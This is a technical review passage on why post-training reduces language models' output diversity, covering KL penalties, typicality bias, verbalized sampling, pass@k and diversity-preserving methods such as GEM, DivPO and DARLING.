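An experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports the argument about protection. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards diversity directly and has no reference policy. OPT-1.3B then wrote unnatural text, and the geometric mean of its token probabilities was about 1 in 2,344, compared with about 1 in 7 under the usual penalty. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the reward model assigned some reward to meaningless strings, which vastly outnumber sensible ones.

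The critics have the better argument about diversity. The KL penalty preserves whatever variation the reference policy had, including invented facts and clumsy phrasing, and does not favour the variation people want.

### Why did a heavier penalty lower diversity?

In the example with answers A, B and C, two samples have almost no chance of differing when $\beta$ is 0.01 and a 56% chance when $\beta$ is 1. But per-input diversity fell when Kirk and colleagues raised $\beta$ over the same range.

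The formula doesn't require diversity to rise with every increase in $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers 90% and 10% of the time, and the rarer answer's reward is 0.11 higher. At $\beta = 0.05$ the optimum is an even split, but at $\beta = 1$ it is about 89% and 11%, which is less diverse. However, as $\beta$ grows without limit, the optimum must approach the SFT model, which was far more diverse than the RLHF model in the 2023 study. A fall in diversity over the whole range tested is therefore surprising, though not impossible.

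The more likely explanation is that PPO did not reach the optimum. Xiao and colleagues note that the formula assumes the model can represent any distribution over outputs and that training finds the best one. Both assumptions may fail here, because Kirk and colleagues froze most of the network and PPO learns from noisy samples. But this doesn't yet explain why a heavier penalty made the outputs narrower.

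One possibility is that the two halves of the penalty had unequal effects. Written as part of the reward, the penalty is

$$r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \beta \ln \pi(y).$$

The middle term rewards outputs that are typical of the SFT model. The last term rewards outputs that the current policy rarely writes, and it is the only one that protects diversity. If noise or clipping weakened the last term's effect during training, a heavier penalty would mainly push the policy towards the SFT model's most typical summaries. Without the last term, and with $\beta = 1$, the best policy in the example would always give answer A.

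Length might also have contributed to the narrowing. The penalty adds up over tokens, so a policy can reduce it by writing shorter summaries, which may leave less room for variation.

These explanations are untested. Measuring the KL divergence, entropy and output length at each value of $\beta$ would help to tell them apart. A heavy KL penalty should keep the policy close to the SFT model, so if the divergence is small but diversity is still low, the sampling or the diversity measures need checking.

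### Do annotators prefer familiar text?

So far, equally good answers have received the same reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer the more typical of such answers. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they have encountered them before, and judge statements to be truer when they are easy to process. Annotators may therefore choose the more conventional of two equally good jokes.

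Zhang and colleagues write this typicality bias into the reward:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the output's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. The probability under a pretrained model serves as a measure of how typical a text is. Substituting this reward into the optimal policy gives

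$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Equally useful outputs differ only in the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}$. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. With $\gamma = 2$, an output that is three times as likely as another under the reference policy becomes nine times as likely after training. With an unbiased reward, it would remain three times as likely.

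Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they checked whether the more typical response was rated as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one pretrained model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. If $\alpha = 0.57$ is read as a Bradley–Terry coefficient, as in their theory, a response whose tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as the other's would win about 64% of comparisons.

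This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but equally correct responses can differ in usefulness. A typical response may also be clearer or better organised, so some of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference for better writing.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole output. Using the estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 directly in the formula with $\beta = 0.05$ gives $\gamma = 12.4$, which would turn a ratio of 5 to 3 into more than 500 to 1. For summaries of 40 tokens, the equivalent $\alpha$ for the total is 0.57/40, or about 0.014. Then $\gamma$ is only 1.29, and the same ratio rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. These numbers also depend on the scale of the reward model's scores. Typicality bias could thus be a major or minor cause of collapse, and the HelpSteer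 estimate isn't enough to tell which.

### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. The prompt asks the model for several responses, each with a probability, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, whereas the most typical response to a request for a distribution is itself varied.

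One test was to write a story beginning "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary prompt, three sample stories all began with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced one story about a friend's email from someone moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Across creative writing tasks, the method increased embedding diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

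| Task | One response per request | List of responses | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, simply asking for a list brought nearly all the improvement. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version of the method reduced quality somewhat, especially in small models.

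*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent test, was less favourable to verbalized sampling. It compared the method with a prompt asking for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers and the instructions in the user's prompt, verbalized sampling covered 93.8% of the valid answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the plain request covered 92.4%. With GPT-4o, verbalized sampling covered 87.2% and the plain request 92.8%. These questions have definite lists of answers, so the result doesn't contradict the gains for stories and poems.

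Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems across the training stages of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Verbalized sampling, a different way of prompting, kept it at around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's score. Karouzos and colleagues concluded from Olmo 3 that changes at inference time alone can't solve diversity collapse, but they tested only removing the visible reasoning, not changing the prompt.

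Typicality bias can explain at most part of this loss of diversity. Diversity fell more than twice as much during SFT, before preference training had begun, as it did during DPO. The prompt's success does not identify the cause either, since the prompt would work equally well if SFT or a small $\beta$ had narrowed the answers to ordinary requests but left the model able to write varied lists.

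## When is lower diversity a real loss?

Some of the outputs a model loses in training are mistakes, and others are good answers. Most diversity scores count both alike, so we can't tell from a lower score whether users are worse off.

One argument holds that a better model must be less varied, because there are more ways to be wrong than right. To test it, suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers are good. Let $D_g$ be the chance that two good answers differ from each other, and $D_b$ the same chance for two bad answers. A good answer always differs from a bad one, so the chance that any two samples differ is

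$$D = p^2 D_g + (1-p)^2 D_b + 2p(1-p).$$

If every bad answer differs from the others, $D_b$ is 1. With $D_g$ at 0.5, raising the share of good answers from 30% to 95% then lowers $D$ from 0.96 to 0.55, even though the good answers are as varied as before. But if the bad answers are all alike, for instance because the model keeps returning an empty page, $D_b$ is 0 and the same improvement raises $D$ from 0.47 to 0.55. The argument therefore depends on bad answers being more varied than good ones. In Olmo 3, removing errors explained nearly all of the diversity loss on one programming benchmark but little of it on instructions with checkable requirements.

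### Counting only the good answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measure "effective semantic diversity", which gives no credit for bad outputs. For code, they wrote 108 prompts that describe a function's input but not what the function should compute, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if their results match on every test. The basic score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

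Stories have no such test, so GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair's score is the product of three numbers: the two quality ratings and one minus the similarity. If every quality rating is either 0 or 1, the average score is $p^2 D_g$ in the notation above. In the first example, this average rises from 0.045 to 0.45, while the ordinary diversity score falls by almost half.

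The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each in a small and a 70-billion-parameter version, plus post-trained versions from Meta and the Tülu project. The table gives effect sizes, which are differences in average score divided by the standard deviation. Shypula and colleagues treat an effect size above 0.8 as large.

| Comparison | Quality | Effective diversity | Diversity regardless of quality |
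|---|---|---|---|
| Code, SFT to DPO | +0.51 | +0.39 | −1.52 |
| Code, SFT to reinforcement learning | +3.19 | +2.49 | −2.29 |
| Stories, SFT to DPO | +1.52 | +0.96 | −1.61 |
| Stories, SFT to reinforcement learning | +5.79 | +2.76 | −4.67 |

Preference-tuned models looked less diverse than SFT models when quality was ignored, but they had higher effective diversity, which takes quality into account. The gain from DPO on code was not statistically significant. Both preference-tuned and SFT models had higher effective diversity than the base models.

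Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. They scored higher on overall diversity only because many more of their programs were valid. For example, out of 32 programs, an SFT model might write 12 valid ones, 9 of them distinct, while a preference-tuned model writes 24 valid ones, 14 of them distinct. The preference-tuned model is better for someone who samples only 32 programs, but someone who can easily sample many more and discard the failures might prefer the SFT model, since its valid programs repeat less.

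These results are less general than the effect sizes suggest. The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning appears to rest on three Tülu 3 models, each tested with three prompt templates. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning stage came after DPO and used verifiable rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of classic RLHF. On a second set of ten creative prompts, reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT was no longer statistically significant.

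The raw scores in the appendix also conflict with the main results. For code, diversity of wording rises from SFT to PPO in the raw scores but falls in the statistical tests. Some effective diversity scores exceed the share of valid programs, which is impossible under the basic count. The distinction between good and bad variety is sound, but the exact effect sizes need confirmation.

### One answer that covers several

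A model's answers may also become more alike because each one covers more material. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this by comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones, such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?" They sampled five answers per question.

On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, and the average length rose from 37 words to 412. GPT-4 classified most of the base model's answers as either "yes" or "no". It classified many more of the chat model's answers as presenting both sides. The chat model was also more consistent from one sample to the next.

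Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different views appear in different samples, to Overton pluralism, where one answer presents a range of reasonable views. A user who asks only once might well prefer Overton pluralism, because the base model could answer with a bare "yes", and the opposing view would appear only in samples the user never sees.

To check whether the chat answers had lost anything useful, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how fully a chat answer covered the information in each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. On the open-ended questions, the base answers with the most information missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that better quality and the merging of information into one response largely explain the apparent loss of diversity, contrary to earlier results, including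 those of Kirk and colleagues.

The method can show that one answer from the chat model covers most of what a judge finds useful in a few answers from the base model. It is less suited to finding unusual ideas that the judge undervalues, and a model like GPT-4, which was trained on human preferences, may rate unconventional answers as unhelpful. Sampling at temperature 0.5 also hides some of the base model's range. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only question answering in English and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

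The explanation also can't apply to every task. It works for opinions because one balanced answer can include five of them, but a model can't combine five different stories into one in the same way. A summary of a Reddit post has room for only a few facts, so a model that leaves the young man's first date out of every summary doesn't make up for the omission elsewhere.

### The kind of variety people want

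Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that whether variation is desirable, and what form it should take, depends on the request. They distinguish eight types of request.

| Type of request | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
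| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Factual enquiry | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Creative elements such as plot, genre or tone |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

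In their user study, 11 people judged whether 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers differed in a meaningful way. Language models given the relevant definition from the table matched the majority judgement closely, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding diversity and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. Each type had only 15 pairs, and the study left out mathematical problems because the raters lacked the expertise. Even so, the results suggest that a single score for all tasks can miss the differences people care about.

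Jain and colleagues also think that the supposed trade-off between diversity and quality may come from measuring both without regard to the task. Their evidence comes from prompting finished models in different ways, so it doesn't show that a training stage can raise quality without narrowing the range of a model's usual answers.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected real user queries in a dataset called Infinity-Chat and examined similarity within and between models on open-ended requests, where variety is usually welcome. Similarity between models matters because someone who finds one model repetitive may turn to another for fresh ideas. If both models draw on the same few ideas, switching won't help much, even if each model varies its wording.

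Their best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor involving time". They report that different models' answers to it fall into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They plotted the answers, ran clustering and spectral analyses, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. None of these checks supported the two-cluster description.

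Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, where Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles advice on a broken boiler, even if the writers have nothing else in common. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the reported similarity to the shared topic, though a smaller effect remained. Third, they found that prompting reliably made the answers more diverse, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* describes such measures as inadequate.

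Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. Even if it is, the similarity between models can't be attributed to RLHF without further tests, because companies also train on much of the same web text and on synthetic data from similar sources.

### A narrow default or a lost ability

Suppose a model always recommends a recipe with meat by default. If it switches to a vegan one on request, the user only has to write one extra sentence. If it can't switch, the user has lost something more important. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) calls the first case default collapse and the second a loss of steerability.

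One study used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six such values, it fine-tuned models towards one side and, in separate runs, towards the other. The models were versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. All three were trained with SFT, GPT-4.1 mini also with DPO, and Llama-3.1 also with RLHF.

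At each checkpoint, Dierking and colleagues first asked neutral questions, then described one side and told the model to answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model could answer for either side when told to. Under SFT, the favoured side dominated the neutral answers after a small fraction of the first epoch. With further training, the models increasingly gave the favoured answer even when told to take the other side. Both effects extended to questions about work and family, which the training data had left out. Both also occurred with DPO and RLHF, where a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability.

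Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models refused to take the other side or could no longer identify it. They described one side and asked the models which of two answers expressed it. The models failed this recognition test on most of the questions where steering had failed. The researchers then fine-tuned the final Llama models on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default.

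The quick recovery suggests that the models may not have forgotten the other side. To pass the recognition test, a model must pick the right answer for both sides, so one that has learned to always choose the favoured action scores zero even if it has retained the other side. Some checkpoints that failed the multiple-choice test could still argue for the other side in free-form text, which fits this explanation, although that ability also declined with more training. The recognition and steering prompts were similarly worded, so part of the recovery may be due to their shared format.

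The experiment used a deliberately one-sided training signal, whereas ordinary post-training mixes several aims. It shows that ordinary training methods can damage steerability, but not how much steerability today's chatbots have lost. It also qualifies the reassuring results from Lake and colleagues, because a model that gives balanced answers by default might still be unable to argue one side well when a user needs it to.

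### The cost for repeated sampling

When a program can check answers automatically, a user can sample many and keep one that passes. A rare correct answer is then valuable, and pass@k measures the chance of finding at least one in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves the easy problem 30% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. Afterwards, it solves the easy problem 90% of the time and the hard one 0.05% of the time.

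| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 56% |

The trained model does almost three times as well on a single attempt, but it has nearly lost the ability to solve the hard problem. With 256 attempts, the earlier model solves both problems almost every time.

Real models show milder versions of this pattern, such as the fall in pass@k that Dang and colleagues observed during SFT. Yue and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and took the decline in pass@k at large $k$ as evidence that this training doesn't extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model can do.

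In June 2026, Chen and colleagues offered a different interpretation, which they call overtraining. Their Qwen model's pass@256 fell between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems. Over the same period, its success rate on those problems rose from 69% to 77%, but its accuracy on a separate validation set stayed at about 72%. By the end, problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 64% of training, up from 16% at the start.

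If a model solves a problem even once in eight attempts, further training on that problem may not improve pass@256. With a true success rate of 1/8, pass@256 is already $1 - (7/8)^{256}$, which differs from 1 by about one part in 700 trillion. The training can still concentrate the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often and make it worse at other problems.

Chen and colleagues tested this by updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates produced progressively larger declines. During ordinary training, the model came to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. The average can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve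 new problems, which weakens the inference that Yue and colleagues drew.

The account has two weaknesses. One success in eight attempts doesn't establish a success rate of 1/8. A problem with a success rate of 0.2% will have at least one success in about 1.6% of groups of eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 40%, so further training on it could still help. Zero successes in 256 attempts also doesn't prove that a problem is unsolvable, because a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some problems would therefore appear to become solvable or unsolvable by chance alone. The experiment that trained only on failed problems is stronger evidence than these counts.

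All these pass@k results come from models trained on reasoning tasks, mostly with verifiable rewards. They don't show how classic RLHF affects summaries or conversation, where no checker can pick out one good answer among 256. Even in mathematics, a user without a checker has to rely on something like majority voting. Voting improved Olmo 3's base model far more than its post-trained versions, but the base model was still less accurate than they were.

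### Which losses matter for which request

In summarisation, losing variety between samples usually matters little, because the reader wants one good summary. It matters more if every sample omits the same important fact, since generating another summary won't supply it. It also matters if the model opens every summary with the same template, because people who read many of them will notice the repetition even if each summary is accurate.

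When an instruction has one right answer, the answer itself doesn't need to vary, and a model that stops giving wrong answers has improved. Lower diversity can still be a loss on problems the model rarely solves. If training removes its only successful approach, a user who samples many answers and checks them will no longer find a correct one. Different explanations of the same answer also help a student who didn't follow the first one.

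In story writing, a narrower range of plots is a loss even if each story is better written, because people who use the same model may all receive versions of one plot. A better prompt may recover some of the range, as verbalized sampling suggests, but only for users who know to ask for it.

A contested question may call for one balanced answer, and giving it consistently isn't a problem. The loss of diversity is more serious if the model presents one side as the only reasonable view, or can't make the opposing case for someone preparing for a debate. Sampling the default answer sixteen times can reveal one-sidedness, but testing whether the model can make the opposing case requires asking it to argue each side.

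## Can a training method keep both generalisation and diversity?

Researchers have proposed remedies for diversity loss at every stage of the pipeline. Most aim for more varied outputs at the same quality, which is useful but doesn't settle the question raised by the 2023 study. To keep both generalisation and diversity, a method would have to match RLHF on inputs from an unfamiliar source and still give varied outputs there, and few experiments have tested a remedy that way.

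### A gentler loss for supervised fine-tuning

In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) first examine how the cross-entropy loss changes a model's logits, the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities. Each training step raises the logit of the demonstrated token and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. If the demonstration says "I like coffee", the step also lowers the logit of "tea", even though "tea" would be a sensible continuation.

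Their method, GEM, lowers the other logits by different amounts. If $f_j$ is the current probability of token $j$, GEM uses

$$q_j = \frac{f_j^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k f_k^{1/\beta}}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

where $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty. Suppose there are four possible tokens and the demonstration contains the third. Apart from the learning rate, the logits change as follows.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (demonstrated) | Token 4 |
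|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change under cross-entropy | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| Change under GEM, β = 0.7 | −0.46 | −0.31 | +0.83 | −0.06 |

Compared with ordinary SFT, GEM takes more probability from the likeliest competing token and less from rare tokens, which therefore keep their probability for longer. It needs no second network and uses about as much memory and time as SFT.

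If a token has probability $p$ in the training data, GEM's optimum gives it a probability proportional to $p^\beta$. A 90/10 split in the data becomes about 82/18 at $\beta = 0.7$. A perfectly trained cross-entropy model would produce the same split if sampled at temperature 1.43. Any further benefit must come from what happens before training reaches the optimum, especially to tokens that never appear in the demonstrations.

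Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a set of instructions with answers from several models. The entropy of its outputs was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. Quality on a single attempt was almost identical, with chat win rates of 24.9% and 24.5%. The extra variety helped with repeated sampling. When a reward model chose the best of 32 answers, the win rate was 3.1 points higher with GEM than with cross-entropy. On the HumanEval programming problems, pass@100 was 82.5% with GEM and 75.5% with cross-entropy.

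The closest experiment to an out-of-distribution test checked for forgetting on six benchmarks, including school mathematics and general knowledge. Average scores fell by 0.3 points after GEM and 1.5 points after cross-entropy. This suggests that GEM preserves existing skills slightly better, but it doesn't show whether the model applies its new training to unfamiliar requests. The results also don't show whether the extra diversity remains after later preference training, which matters because Li and colleagues intend SFT as preparation for it.

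### Several sources of demonstrations

Changing the data is an alternative to changing the loss. SFT on outputs from several teacher models teaches a mixture of their distributions, so the student's diversity depends more on how much the teachers' outputs differ than on how many teachers there are. If four teachers each always give one answer and all four answers differ, a student that learns the mixture perfectly gives different answers in 75% of pairs of samples, but if all four give the same answer, the extra teachers add no diversity.

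Schaffelder and Gatt's experiments with synthetic text support training on data from several sources, and Karouzos and colleagues recommend this based on evidence from Olmo 3. The GEM results suggest that it doesn't fully prevent the loss of diversity. UltraFeedback contains answers from many models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, but training on it with cross-entropy still resulted in much lower entropy than training with GEM.

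More sources may also help on new inputs by covering more topics, as adding news articles to the Reddit data did. This makes the effect of using more teachers hard to interpret. A fair test would keep the prompts and average answer quality fixed and vary only the number of teachers.

### Other divergences in DPO

At the preference stage, early proposals replaced the reverse KL divergence on which DPO rests. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, show that DPO's loss works with a whole family of divergences. Write $u$ for an output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Ordinary DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \ln u$, becomes $-\beta/u$ for forward KL, so the loss is

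$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{u_l} - \frac{\beta}{u_w}\right),$$

with $u_w$ for the preferred output and $u_l$ for the rejected one.

If training leaves the preferred output's probability unchanged and cuts the rejected output's to a tenth, the difference in implicit reward is $2.3\beta$ in ordinary DPO but $9\beta$ with forward KL. To reach $9\beta$, ordinary DPO would have to change the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities by a factor of about 8,100. Under forward KL, raising the preferred output's probability can add at most $\beta$ to the difference, so the loss does little to concentrate probability on that output.

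Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and sampled 25 responses per prompt. Accuracy in the table appears to be the share of human comparisons that the model ranks correctly. If so, guessing would score 50%.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.2% | 0.880 | 0.151 |
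| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most varied wording but lost most of what the model had learned about human preferences. Jensen–Shannon, a symmetric measure that falls between the two KL directions, kept almost all of this learning but added little variety. These methods let a developer choose a point on the trade-off, but they don't remove it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this flexibility might also make models more robust to unfamiliar inputs, but this comparison used prompts from the same dataset as training.

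### Separate weights for diversity and the reference policy

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give separate weights to the two halves of the KL penalty, the one that favours outputs typical of the reference policy and the one that favours variety. Their objective, which they call soft preference learning, is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi), \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha},$$

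where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the usual objective. A DPO-style loss with the same two weights avoids reinforcement learning.

In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the usual optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ gave B 97% of the probability. Doubling only the entropy weight, to $\alpha = 0.1$, gives B 85% and A 15%. The probability of C, which people clearly disliked, remains negligible. The chance that two samples differ rises from 6% to 25%.

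The new optimum is the DPO optimum with the probability of each whole output raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. This resembles sampling at a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$, but ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time. Raising whole-output probabilities to a power preserves their order, so the best answer remains the most likely. However, the total probability of nonsense can still be large, because it can be spread over a vast number of texts that are each improbable.

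Slocum and colleagues illustrate the difference with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct twice wrote about a Dr Amelia caring for her father. At temperature 1.4, one of its stories became fragments of code and stray names. The model trained with $\alpha/\beta = 2$ wrote about Dr Alanna and her mother, then Dr Emma Hughes and her sister, although the second story was muddled.

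They report a better balance of diversity and quality than DPO with higher temperatures, and higher accuracy on difficult mathematics with repeated sampling. Training used general conversations, while one quality test was Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 requests mostly about programming, business and software. The Arena-Hard result is some evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show whether quality fell less on the new requests than it would have with ordinary DPO.

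Quality also declined when $\alpha$ was large, possibly because raters disagreed on about 37% of comparisons in the training data. Much of that disagreement is probably noise, so a model that reproduced all of it would also reproduce the raters' mistakes.

### Preferring rare good outputs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps DPO's loss but changes the pairs it trains on. The model writes a pool of responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO then trains the model to prefer the most unusual of the high-scoring responses over the most common of the low-scoring ones, whereas ordinary DPO would use the best and worst responses.

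If scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30%, any response scoring at least 7 can be preferred, and any scoring 3 or less can be rejected. A rare response that scores 7.5 can therefore be chosen as the preferred response over a common one that scores 10. At a threshold of zero, DivPO becomes ordinary DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues tried measuring rarity by the model's own probabilities, by word frequencies and by another language model's judgement.

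In one task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated fictional people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before training, more than 10% of the first names were Astrid. The researchers sampled 10,000 people from each model and measured diversity as the number of unique values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. Diversity was 8.5% after online DPO and 54.1% after online DivPO, with similar reward scores. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points, and the DivPO figure is more than six times the DPO figure. This task can't test generalisation because every output answered the same prompt that was used in training.

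The other main task asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. On 1,000 new titles, DivPO with a 30% threshold was 74.6% more diverse than DPO and scored 6.4% lower on quality. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama model turn each list into a one-paragraph story. Sixteen stories with the same title contained an average of 814 different words when written from DivPO's lists and 708 when written from DPO's. The DivPO stories therefore had 15% more different words, and their reward score was 2% lower. This gain is much smaller than the one for the lists, so much of the lists' variety didn't carry over to the stories' vocabulary. The new titles came from the same generator as the training titles, so these results measure diversity at roughly equal in-distribution quality.

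### Multiplying quality by diversity

Reinforcement learning can include diversity in the reward. DARLING, a modification of GRPO introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), multiplies each response's quality score by its diversity score to get the reward. A classifier identifies which responses in a group mean the same thing, and a response's diversity score is the share of the others that differ from it in meaning.

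Suppose the model writes four jokes about programming, and the first two use the same pun on "bug".

| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Product | Advantage with quality only | Advantage with the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.35 |

The advantage is the reward minus the group's average. If the reward is quality alone, training raises the probability of the shared pun most. Rewarding the product of quality and originality instead favours the third joke most, while the fourth still loses probability because originality can't make up for poor quality.

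Li and colleagues also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. If a noisy reward model gives several good answers nearly equal scores, that division turns tiny differences into large ones. Removing it was enough to improve GRPO, so the third row of the next table is the fairest baseline. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

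| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

DARLING produced more than twice as many distinct answers as the better GRPO version, with slightly higher quality. On Arena-Hard's difficult practical requests, however, it scored 31.1% against 33.9% for standard GRPO, a difference within the margin of error. The diversity test also favours DARLING, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier. The model was therefore trained towards a definition of a distinct answer very close to the test's.

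DARLING uses a learned classifier to reward diverse answers. On mathematics problems, rewarding unusual four-word sequences instead often led models to switch language or add reflections on how hard the problem was. With a classifier for mathematical solutions, DARLING raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four competitions from 23.4% under GRPO to 26.9%, and its pass@128 from 53.4% to 61.0%.

These benchmarks differ from the training prompts, and the gains in both quality and variety are encouraging. But conversations with ChatGPT cover so many subjects that the distribution shift may be small. The results also include no matching in-distribution score, so the generalisation gap cannot be calculated.

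### Six roles in one model

*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one model to answer differently under different numbered roles. The system prompt contains only the role, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Without a role, the model gives a single ordinary answer, so a developer can turn on the extra variety only when a request needs it.

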